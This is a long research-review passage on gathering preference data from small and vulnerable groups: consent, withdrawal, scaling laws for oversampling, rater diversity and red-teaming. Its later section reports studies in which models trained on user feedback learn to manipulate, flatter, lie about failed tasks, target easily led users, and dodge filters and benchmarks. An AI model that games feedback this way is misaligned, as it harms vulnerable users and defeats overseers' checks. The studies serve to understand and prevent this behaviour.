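Community partners can correct some of the imbalance. An eating disorder charity could help choose the questions, reject those that are too dangerous, recruit people who are well enough to take part, and hold their contact details. It could also refuse to cooperate with a developer who ignored the last findings, which no individual rater can do. Partners improve the data too. Díaz and colleagues describe a study of social media images posted by young people involved with gangs in Chicago, in which annotators with ties to the community read the images very differently from trained social work students. But if a partner also provides treatment, patients might fear that refusing to take part will affect their care.

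Consent can also come in stages. Before a session, participants would see a mild example and a plain description of the worst material, and agree only to the session itself. A week later, the developer would ask whether it could use their records for training. It would need further permission to share the records with another company or use them for a new purpose, and would treat silence as refusal. Some people will drop out at each stage, so the developer has to recruit more at the start, and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

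Sometimes the best time to ask people for their data is after a crisis. Once Brooks had realised what had happened to him, he gave Adler permission to analyse his conversations with ChatGPT, which ran to over a million words. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools had repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages during the episode. Brooks knew what the records contained and chose who would read them, and nobody was asked to relive a crisis. But donation can't include people who died or who never recovered enough to give permission.

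Paying raters from vulnerable groups too little exploits them, and paying them too much may persuade them to ignore a risk. Paying them the same decent hourly rate as everyone else limits both problems. It matters more to pay for the whole session even if someone stops after five minutes, because then they lose no money by leaving. Developers should also pay everyone they screen, including the hundreds of people they turn away.

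These measures won't bind a future owner unless the developer plans for one. Character.AI's policy allowed user data to be transferred in a sale. To prevent creditors from selling raw conversations, a developer could instead commit to deleting them on a fixed date, or leave them with the partner and receive only the judgements it needs.

### Withdrawing from a trained model

The right to withdraw is easy to honour while a record sits in a database. After training, the record's influence is spread through the model. Suppose training starts with parameters θ₀ and takes two steps, each with step size η, on two records with losses L₁ and L₂:

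θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L₁(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − η∇L₂(θ₁)

If the first person withdraws, the developer can't remove that person's influence just by adding η∇L₁(θ₀) back. The second step was calculated at θ₁, which depended on the first record, so without that record the second step would have been different too. Training a real reward model takes thousands of such steps. The developer then uses the reward model's scores to tune a language model, and may use that model's answers to train another. Deleting the original record doesn't change any of these models.

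When someone withdraws a record, the only exact way to remove its influence from an ordinary model is to retrain the model without it. A developer can reduce the retraining by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts and training a separate reward model on each, so that a withdrawal affects only one of them. But a rare group's 1,250 comparisons would then average about 62 per part, roughly what one rater provides, and no single model would learn much about the group. The developer would still have to retune the language model. Approximate methods adjust the trained model to reduce a record's influence, but it is difficult to verify that they have removed it.

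The GDPR does not fully settle what a developer owes someone who withdraws. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, but the person can ask the developer to erase their data if it has no other legal ground for keeping them. Whether the developer must also change or delete a model trained on the data depends partly on whether the model still contains personal data. Regulators have gone further when a company collected the data illegally. In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete data that its weight-loss app Kurbo had collected from children under 13 without proper parental consent, and to destroy any algorithms derived from them.

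Withdrawal is especially damaging when few raters represent a group. If three raters represent a 2% group and one leaves, a third of the group's data is lost, and the remaining members may be served worse. That can put pressure on a rater who would rather leave to stay. Recruiting 19 people eases the pressure, since each departure removes only about a twentieth of the data.

Letting people withdraw also conflicts with keeping them anonymous. To delete a person's records on request, the developer or its partner has to keep a key linking those records to the person, and anyone who obtains the key can identify them. Destroying the key removes that risk, but then no one can find the person's records if they change their mind. A workable compromise is for the partner to hold the key until a date announced in advance, accept withdrawals without questions until then, and destroy the key before training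 begins. Participants should be told plainly that they can't take their answers back after that date.

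## When more data from a group improves how the model treats it

Asking more of a small group is easier to justify if the extra data will make the model treat that group better. The data can help a great deal or not at all, depending largely on how much of what the model needs to know about the group it could have learned from people outside it.

### How a group's error falls

Suppose a model predicts the score that people will give an answer. People all agree on how much accuracy and clarity matter, but one group scores every answer a little lower than other people do. The model can learn how much accuracy and clarity matter from anyone's ratings, but it can learn how much lower the group scores only from the group's own ratings.

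Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, turn this idea into a scaling law. A group's expected error is roughly

σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

where n_g is the number of examples from group g and n is the number from everyone. The first term is the error that only the group's own data can reduce, the second is the error that anyone's data can reduce, and δ_g is the error that no amount of data removes. The exponents p and q determine how quickly the errors fall. The group's difficulty, σ_g², covers only the first term, so a model can serve a group badly even though its difficulty is low.

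Now suppose a developer can afford n examples in total and wants the lowest average error across all users. Each group counts in proportion to its prevalence in the population, γ_g. Because n is fixed, dividing the data differently changes only the first term. If the group gets a share α_g of the data, it contributes γ_g σ_g² / (α_g n)^p to the average. At the best split, moving one example from one group to another gains nothing, which means that

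γ_g σ_g² / α_g^(p+1)

is the same for every group. Rearranging gives the best share:

α_g ∝ (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

The exponent 1/(p+1) is less than one, so it shrinks the differences between large and small groups. If all groups are equally difficult, any group smaller than the average group should get at least its population share.

### The best share for a 2% group

For a group with 2% of the population and the same difficulty as everyone else, p = 1 gives

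√0.02 / (√0.02 + √0.98) = 12.5%

or 1,250 of 10,000 comparisons, the number used in earlier examples. If p is 0.5, the best share is about 7%.

Oversampling lowers the average error because each extra example from the same group improves the model less than the one before. Starting from proportional sampling with p = 1, one more comparison from the group lowers the average error 49 times as much as one more from anyone else, even though the group is only 2% of users.

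The table shows how error changes when the developer moves from proportional sampling to the best share. It includes only the part of the error that depends on a group's own data.

| p | Best share for the 2% group | Group's error | Everyone else's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | −84% | +12% | −36% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | −46% | +2.6% | −3.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.8% | −12% | +0.4% | −0.2% |

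The average improves, but 98% of users do slightly worse. The case for oversampling is very strong in the top row and weak in the bottom row, so it depends heavily on p.

The formula also weights all errors equally. If an error harms members of the group ten times as much as other people, the developer can multiply the group's prevalence by ten before calculating its share. That raises the best share to 31% when p is 1 and 26% when p is 0.5, so severity can matter more than the exponent for a vulnerable group.

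### When the formula fails

If σ_g is zero for every group, data from other groups are as useful as a group's own, so every split is equally good. If the exponents differ between groups, the group whose error falls more slowly should take a larger share as the dataset grows.

The scaling law also assumes that data from other groups never hurts. Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in a collection of skin images, where 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from a single study and were all benign. Leaving that study out raised the model's score on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 means it ranks every malignant lesion above every benign one. Preference data from one group can also worsen results for another when the two groups want opposite answers and the model can't tell who is asking.

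Finally, the law holds only above a minimum number of examples. Rolf and colleagues set that minimum between 50 and 2,500 per group, depending on the dataset. A group with 200 comparisons would have fallen below the minimum in two of their five datasets.

### Five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested the law by training simple predictors on images, book reviews and personal records. They kept the size of each training set fixed while varying one group's share of it from none to all.

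| Task | Groups | Smaller group's prevalence | Fitted p for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the pictured thing move by air or land? | Animals, vehicles | 10% | 0.47, 0.54 |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Patients 55 and over, under 55 | 43% | 0.20, 0.13 |
| How many stars did a reviewer give? | History books, fantasy books | 38% | 0.07, 0.02 |
| Did an online student earn a certificate? | Secondary education or less, more | 16% | 0.14, 0.07 |
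| Does a person earn over $50,000? | Women, men | 50% | 0.02, 0.21 |

None of the fitted exponents is close to 1. An exponent of 0.5 gives a 2% group about 7% of the data, and an exponent of 0.1 gives it less than 3%. So 12.5% looks more like an optimistic upper figure than a rule, at least for a group of ordinary difficulty where the model's errors do no more harm than they do to other people. But the fits are uncertain. Rolf and colleagues warn that a range of values can fit the same results, and the exponents differ between groups, which breaks one of the formula's assumptions. Also, none of the groups was rare, and the researchers themselves chose the 10% figure for animals.

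The experiments are more convincing about how oversampling affects average error. Average error hardly changed across a wide middle range of group shares, while the error for each group could change considerably. Average error rose sharply only near the extremes, such as when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the pictures. A developer can therefore often improve results for one group with little increase in average error.

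Rolf and colleagues also checked whether reweighting existing data could replace collecting more. They tried weighting each group to match its share of the population and, on the two image datasets, training for the worst-served group. Both helped most when a group had very few examples, and much less once the data had a good mix. Training for the worst-served group worked better than ordinary weighting. Weighting had little effect on the student and income data and made predictions of book ratings worse. The mix of groups in the data affected results most consistently.

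Telling the model which group each example came from did not make up for scarce data. It could even increase the error for a group with few examples, probably because the model had too little data to learn what was distinctive about the group. A developer who labels users by group to serve them better may therefore need to oversample small groups first.

### A pilot study that could not settle the share

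A developer won't know σ_g or p in advance, but can estimate them from a small pilot sample and use the estimates to plan the full dataset. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with the book reviews. They drew 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the scaling law, and calculated the mix that should give the lowest error for the worse-served genre. They then trained models on new datasets of up to eight times the pilot's size and repeated the procedure ten times.

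On average, this produced a lower worst-genre error than sampling in proportion to the population or splitting the data evenly, without raising the average error. But the recommended mix varied widely across the ten pilots. For a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4%. For 40,000 reviews, the range was 0.002% to 82%.

That range is too wide to help decide how many people to recruit. The pilot also had more than twelve times as many examples from each group as the 200 comparisons proportional sampling would supply from a 2% group. A safer plan is to recruit in stages and measure after each stage whether the group's error is still falling.

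### Groups that gained nothing

The scaling law describes how a group's error changes but doesn't explain why only some groups need their own data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for an explanation in four datasets: coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. For each dataset, they trained a model on a random sample, then trained it further on eleven equal-sized versions of the data, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They repeated each test nine times.

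The table shows how much accuracy changes as a group's share of the later training data rises from 0% to 100%, when that training could adjust the whole model. Each figure comes from a straight line fitted through the eleven results and averages the two sides of the split.

| Task | How the data were split | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Is a comment toxic? | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 9.4 |
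| | Mentions race or not | 3.7 |
| | Mentions gender or not | 2.3 |
| | At random | 0.8 |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Source of the image | 12.9 |
| | Patient's sex | 5.8 |
| | At random | −1.0 |
| Does an X-ray show fluid around the lungs? | Front or side view | 3.4 |
| | Patient's age | 0.9 |
| | Patient's gender | 0.4 |
| | Patient's race | −0.3 |
| | At random | 0.0 |

For the X-ray model, data from white and non-white patients were practically interchangeable, so a hospital would not have improved the model by recruiting more non-white patients. However, Alloula and colleagues caution that such a coarse division could hide differences between particular ethnic groups.

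The comments that mention sexual orientation are the closest thing here to data from a rare group. They make up only 3% of the dataset and gained the most of any group. But a developer wouldn't raise their share from 0% to 100%. On the fitted line, raising it from 2% to 12.5% would add about one point of accuracy. The true gain might be nearer two points, since the models' loss changed about twice as fast at the extremes as over the full range. These comments are also about a group, and its members may not have written them.

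### The latent separation hypothesis

Before a model makes a decision, it converts each input into a list of numbers called a latent representation. Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the data matters only if the model represents the group differently from other people. If toxic comments about men and toxic comments about women produce similar numbers, the model can learn to recognise one from examples of the other, but if the numbers differ, it needs examples of both.

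The clearest example is the digit experiment, in which a model classified digits as odd or even. Its representations of red and green digits were similar, and changing the mix of colours made almost no difference to its accuracy. Its representations of digits above and below five were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits, and accuracy on either set dropped sharply as its share of the data fell.

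Alloula and colleagues measure the difference between two groups by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the groups assign to any event. It is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap. The comparison uses examples with the same correct label, such as toxic comments that mention race and toxic comments that don't. If this distance is at most ε, their theorem guarantees that

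change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

when the developer changes only the groups' shares of the data. The guarantee covers two-way classification and assumes that further training leaves the representations unchanged.

The bound is also loose. With ε at 0.05 and no change in overall accuracy, a group's accuracy could still change by 10 points, more than almost every effect in the table. And although a small distance limits how much the group's share can matter, the share may not matter at all even when the distance is large.

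The evidence for the broader hypothesis is therefore experimental. Groups with more distinct representations generally gained more from their own data, including when the researchers retrained whole models or trained new ones from scratch. The correlations between distinctness and gain ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. The pattern was similar in two large X-ray models, where balancing the data by type of image raised accuracy by about 3 points, but balancing by gender or race had little effect.

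Alloula and colleagues also trained an X-ray model to represent groups more similarly. This removed the effect of changing a group's share of the data, but that effect had been only one point, and overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. The result is some evidence that separation between groups in the model's representations causes the effect, but the loss of accuracy makes the method hard to recommend to developers.

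They argue that common explanations, such as a group being scarce or badly served by the original model, don't reliably predict which groups will benefit from more data. That is true across the datasets, but in the online comments, the only text data they tested, the groups on which the original model was least accurate tended to gain most, with a correlation of 0.93. For language, poor results for a group may still be a useful sign that it needs more data.

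### Testing before recruiting

A developer could apply the hypothesis to a reward model before recruiting widely. It would collect a small set of judgements from the group, run the prompts and answers through the model, and extract the numbers from the model's last layer before the score. It would then compare the group with other raters, separately for accepted and rejected answers. If the group stood out, more of its data would probably help. If it didn't, the money might be better spent on improving the data from everyone.

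Judgements from the group's members are essential because their prompts can show that they ask about different things than other users do, but not that they want different answers to the same question. The test can reduce how many people a developer recruits from a vulnerable group, but the developer still needs to ask some of them.

Small samples also make groups look more distinct than they are. Alloula and colleagues estimate the distance between groups by sorting each number in the representation into 50 bins and comparing how full the bins are. If a sample comes from the same distribution as a much larger comparison group, and that distribution is even across the bins, chance alone produces an apparent distance of about 0.36 with 60 examples, 0.2 with 200 and 0.08 with 1,250. In the skin dataset, whose smallest group had 60 images, even random splits appeared more than 0.25 apart.

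The developer should therefore draw many random groups of the same size and check whether the real group differs more from everyone else than the random groups do. A null result from 200 examples wouldn't prove that the group has no distinctive needs. Alloula and colleagues' method also examines one number at a time and averages the results, so it can miss differences that appear only in combinations of numbers. They warn that companies could misuse such tests to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups.

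### Who rates language models

Both sets of experiments use models that predict a label or a number. The evidence for language models, which write answers, is less direct. Mukherjee and colleagues varied a minority's share of preference data, but they simulated the preferences.

Ali and colleagues collected real ratings from 1,095 people, each of whom judged five answers on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The percentage differences they report between groups, including the 44% difference in emotional awareness mentioned earlier, are differences in the odds of a higher rating. The last column below shows what these mean when half of the comparison group agrees that an answer has the quality.

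| Group and comparison group | Quality | Change in odds | Share of the group that would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | +28% | 56% |
| Black and white participants | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
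| Black and white participants | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% | 37% |

These are real differences, but the groups overlap heavily. There was no detectable difference between Americans and Germans on any of the five qualities.

The study mostly shows how little a small sample can reveal about small groups. The estimated difference from white participants in emotional awareness was a 44% increase in the odds for both the 138 Black participants and the 23 participants of Middle Eastern or North African background, but it was statistically significant only for the larger group. The 18 participants who used they/them pronouns also showed no significant differences, and the six American Indian or Alaska Native participants don't appear in the regression results.

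The uncertainty in those two estimates suggests that a study would need roughly 70 to 100 raters from the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, a proportional sample would need 3,500 to 5,000 people to include that many members.

Ali and colleagues found that training models on one group's ratings instead of another's changed only the quality that participants had rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, had no detectable effect on emotional awareness. Switching from men's to women's ratings changed toxicity about a seventh as much as going from no training to training on everyone's ratings. GPT-4o-mini did all the scoring, and it agreed with human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 answers.

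One reason for the modest effects may be that people within a group differ a lot. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict how individuals would judge texts in five tasks, using each person's demographic characteristics. The predictions improved mainly because the models learned the habits of particular raters, and the models learned little about how demographic groups judge texts. In the scaling law, that suggests a small σ_g for broad demographic groups. It is much weaker evidence about groups defined by a specific need, such as people who use screen readers, because their members have an obvious reason to want the same thing.

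Elle found that how closely reward models matched people's opinions varied more between models than between demographic groups. A developer might therefore help a group more by choosing a better starting model than by recruiting more raters. But the models tended to match the same groups best, so a better starting model may leave the groups' ranking unchanged.

### When the answers are all alike

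Adding raters doesn't help if none of the answers they see is the one they want. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, and all four candidate answers are secular. A rater who would like an answer that draws on their faith can choose only the least unsatisfying one, and the record won't show what they wanted.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by a team based mainly at Meta, tested how often this happens. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For a range of everyday requests, people chose between a language model's default answer and answers written to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards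 secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model generated four answers to a request, on average only 15% of the sets included at least one traditional answer.

They then tested whether standard training could teach a model to favour particular values. For each prompt from PRISM, they had GPT-4o choose the answer that best fitted a given value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning barely worked with the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 different models. The fine-tuned models beat the originals at expressing the chosen value only about as often as chance would predict.

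One consistent judge made every choice in the experiment, so it was like giving a single group with uniform preferences 100% of the data. The model still did not learn what the group wanted, because the answers differed too little.

The researchers' remedy was to ask one model to write four answers together and tell it to make them "represent diverse values". This produced more useful comparisons than 21 models writing independently. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and models fine-tuned on the new sets beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

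Suppose a 2% group wants traditional answers and its members judge 200 sets of four answers. At the original rate, about 30 of those sets would include a traditional answer. Oversampling the group to 1,250 sets would raise that number to about 190. Varying the answers instead would raise it to 120 without any recruiting, and doing both would raise it to 750. Varying the answers costs the least and places no extra burden on the group, so it makes sense to do it first.

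The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where raters disagree. Raters also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

Asking for candidate answers that reflect diverse values may not produce the answer a particular group needs. Four answers about dieting could reflect four different outlooks on life and still all include calorie targets. To learn what would help someone with anorexia, a developer may have to let people with experience of the illness write or edit the candidate answers before anyone rates them.

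## What vulnerable users' ratings and red-teaming reveal about harm

Even when a good answer is among the candidates, the person it would help most may not choose it. Someone with an eating disorder may prefer the strictest diet plan, and someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them may prefer the answer that agrees. Preference data record what people like at the moment of rating, but developers who collect ratings from vulnerable users usually want to know about their welfare, meaning how they fare after acting on an answer. If preference and welfare differ most for the people at greatest risk, oversampling their ratings could make a model more dangerous to them.

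### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training on user feedback could lead to "feedback gaming", their term for earning good ratings by harmful means such as manipulation or lies. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs up from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to the users, the users rated its answers, and the researchers adjusted the model to make well-rated answers more likely.

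They tried four settings. At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage the urge |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after the user made the choice | Leave out the risks |
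| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The model had already gone through safety training and in most cases behaved well at first, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

Williams and colleagues accept that many people who talk to a chatbot about a drug problem would not reward it for encouraging drug use, so they reran the therapy setting with users who mostly rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while advising everyone else properly. It could tell the two groups apart from background details in each conversation, such as hints that a user was independent or easily led. The effect remained when the researchers no longer told the model that these users were gullible.

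As the earlier pooling examples showed, a small group's data often can't help its members unless the model can identify who is asking. But if the model can do that, the group's ratings can also harm them.

Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards, and both partly failed. Mixing standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often changed little, and did not change at all when only 2% of users rewarded bad behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the problem.

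The experiments used only simulated users, which rewarded harmful answers because the researchers had designed them to. The study therefore shows that feedback gaming can happen, but it can't show how often vulnerable people reward harmful answers. The 2% result comes only from the therapy setting. Llama-3-8B is small and old by 2026 standards, and the largest of the Google Gemma-2 models that gave similar results had only 27 billion parameters.

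Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues name one exception: raters who hold the conversations themselves, as PRISM's participants did. A developer who wants authentic data from a vulnerable group would probably ask its raters to do the same.

### What real users reward

Evidence from real users has since made the worry more credible. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because OpenAI changed several things at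 once, the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

People can like an answer that doesn't benefit them. In a controlled experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict. Those who got the sycophantic one rated its answers 0.38 points higher for quality and were more likely to want to use it again. They were also more convinced that they were in the right (by 1.06 points) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.51 points). The participants weren't selected for being vulnerable, so the gap between what people prefer and what is good for them isn't limited to people in crisis.

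*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence. The study used AI classifiers to find conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, such as one in which Claude confirms that the government is following the user. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

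Users still gave high ratings when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, and most of them went on believing it. They gave ratings well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and the conversation showed signs of harm, which often included regret. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". People can apparently report a harm once they notice it, but people with a delusion have trouble recognizing it. Asking users to rate an answer again a week later would therefore catch harms they had noticed by then but miss delusions they still held.

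Sharma and colleagues also found that the risk of distortion rose with the user's vulnerability. They did not split the ratings by vulnerability, however, so the study doesn't show whether vulnerable users reward harmful answers more than other people do. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked something else about it. More reassuringly, when the researchers used a standard Anthropic reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to elicit such behaviour, the chosen answers were about as likely to be harmful as answers picked at random. The reward model therefore neither favoured harmful answers, as users apparently did, nor selected against them.

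### Oversampling people who want reassurance

*Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for well-being, argues that when ratings reward affirmation, models learn to confuse supporting people with endorsing their beliefs. If members of a vulnerable group are more likely to reward affirmation, oversampling them would strengthen this tendency.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, came closest to testing this. They used an existing method for training empathetic chatbots, which rewards a model for improving a simulated user's mood. Some of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0% to 50% and changed nothing else. They then gave the trained models 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at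 fault.

The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left that figure unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in validation-seekers' share of the training data raised it by 3.1 points according to one AI judge and 4.4 according to another. If every member of a 2% group wanted validation, and the group's share of the training data were raised to 12.5%, the model would mislead about 3 to 5 more of every 100 at-fault posters.

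In models trained with 25% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement rose by 13 points for at-fault posters who made no special request, and by 11 points even for those who asked to be told if they were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out what had changed. In this theory, a model endorses a poster when the apparent evidence in their favour exceeds a threshold, c. If d measures how well the model separates the two kinds of poster, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

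share endorsed among posters not at fault = Φ(d/2 − c)

share endorsed among posters at fault = Φ(−d/2 − c)

The original model endorsed 61% of the posters who were not at fault and 34% of those who were, which gives a sensitivity (d) of about 0.69 and a response criterion (c) of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46 and raised d by 0.12, which corresponds to endorsing 79% and 50%. The model distinguished the two groups slightly better than before but endorsed both more often, so more training in recognising fault would not solve the problem.

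When the researchers instead let the model see during training what each user wanted, it endorsed at least 96% of the posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others. This matches the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. A model that can identify the people who reward harmful answers gives them much worse answers, rather than giving everyone somewhat worse ones.

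These users were simulated too, and the main model had only 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also tested six empathetic chatbots that other teams had released. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six endorsed them more often than the original models did, according to both AI judges, but those five chatbots differed from the models they were built from in several ways.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes when training on preferences increases agreement with the user. To a first approximation, it does so if the reward model scores answers that agree with the user higher on average than answers that don't. A small group can change which answers score higher when everyone else is nearly indifferent. Suppose 98% of raters choose a candid answer over a flattering one 52% of the time, while the other 2% choose the flattering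 one 95% of the time. Flattery then wins 48.9% of comparisons. If the developer raises the small group's share to 12.5%, flattery wins 53.9%. With a penalty strength β of 0.1 and a starting model that gives each answer half the time, that change raises the tuned model's rate of flattery from 40% to 83%.

Weighting the group back to 2% would undo this change, but a model that recognises the group could still learn to flatter its members. Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement in the reward just enough to keep sycophancy from rising. Zhang and colleagues tried their own penalties, and the results varied between training runs.

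Vulnerable people's ratings are still useful for detecting harms that they notice at once. A blind user knows when instructions don't work with a screen reader, and people usually know when they have been insulted. The case for oversampling ratings is strong for these harms, but weak when a harmful response feels helpful.

### The same answer, judged for a different person

Ratings from people outside the group have a different flaw, because an answer can look safe to a rater who doesn't know who asked for it. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much that knowledge matters in *Safe for Whom?*. They used Reddit posts to write 48 questions about health and personal finance that almost anyone might ask, then gave them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any information about the user.

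People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. The researchers kept 72 profiles, three for each level of vulnerability in each of eight themes. Each profile contained 14 facts, such as income and debts. OpenAI's o3 model scored every answer for safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular client. The score was based on how likely and severe any harm would be, and whether the answer included adequate safeguards.

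Once the judge knew who was asking, answers to low-vulnerability clients scored 5 to 6, at least as high as for a generic user. For medium-vulnerability clients, scores changed little for financial advice but fell from 5 to 4 for health advice. For highly vulnerable clients, scores fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The pattern was similar for all three models and in both subjects.

The models had no way to know about a client's debts or illness, so the drop measures the danger of advising a stranger and doesn't show that the models misjudged what they knew. Kempermann and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the question included one, three or five facts about the client. Professionals ranked the facts by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them. The two top-five lists shared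 4.5 facts on average for health and 3.75 for finance, so people expect to mention most of what professionals think matters.

Adding five facts to the question raised the score for highly vulnerable clients only from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. The order in which the facts were added made no significant difference. Either five facts are too few, or the models don't use them well enough.

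The main weakness of the study is its AI judge. Kempermann and colleagues refined its instructions over several rounds but did not check its scores against human experts' scores. They trust the direction of the effect more than its size. The judge may also have given answers lower scores just because the client's profile described someone in serious trouble. The researchers could have tested this by having it score answers that experts had written for these clients, which a sound judge should rate as safe. The clients were also fictional, and three per level and theme can't represent all vulnerable people.

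The study still points to a problem with ordinary preference data. A rater who sees only a question and two answers knows as little about the user as the judge who knew nothing about the client, and will tend to miss the same risks. Vulnerable raters know their own circumstances but may not know which answer is dangerous. A developer needs what the study's informed judge had, which was both the facts about the client and instructions for assessing risk, though these can come from different people.

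### Rare conversations

To learn how a model treats people in danger, a developer also has to find the conversations in which it could hurt them. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains no example is

(1 − 0.001)^1000 = 0.37

or 37%. A sample of about 3,000 reduces the chance to 5%. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its true value would take roughly 96 examples, and so about 96,000 conversations.

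Real harms can be rarer still. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of 1.5 million Claude conversations, or about one in 1,300. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include no such case 47% of the time. They estimate that a service handling 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily.

Recruiting more vulnerable people is an inefficient way to find conversations that involve their vulnerability, because they mostly use chatbots for the same things as everyone else. Suppose 2% of users have a certain condition and one in 50 of their conversations touches on it. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include 0.4 relevant ones on average. Oversampling people with the condition so that they supply 12.5% of the conversations would raise the average to 2.5. A developer who searches for relevant conversations directly,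 or asks testers to write them, could have 1,000.

For red-teaming, it often makes more sense to oversample a type of conversation than a type of person, and topic is a good first criterion. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

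OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that appear only when several conversations are read together. An ordinary request can mean something different if the user hinted the day before that they might hurt someone. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests, this improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. A red-teamer who opens a new account for every test would miss failures that depend on earlier conversations.

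### Test sets filled with rare cases

Because dangerous cases are rare in ordinary use, developers build enriched test sets that contain a much higher proportion of them. They can search real conversations for these cases, write new ones, or keep prompts that earlier models handled badly.

Searching real conversations requires a detector, and even a good one raises many false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 99% of such messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would find 99 of the 100 real cases and flag about 10,000 others. Reviewers would then find about one real case in every 100 messages they read, instead of one in every 10,000. Missed cases are a more serious problem because they never enter the test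 set. People who describe distress in ways the detector doesn't recognize could be left out of a test meant to protect them.

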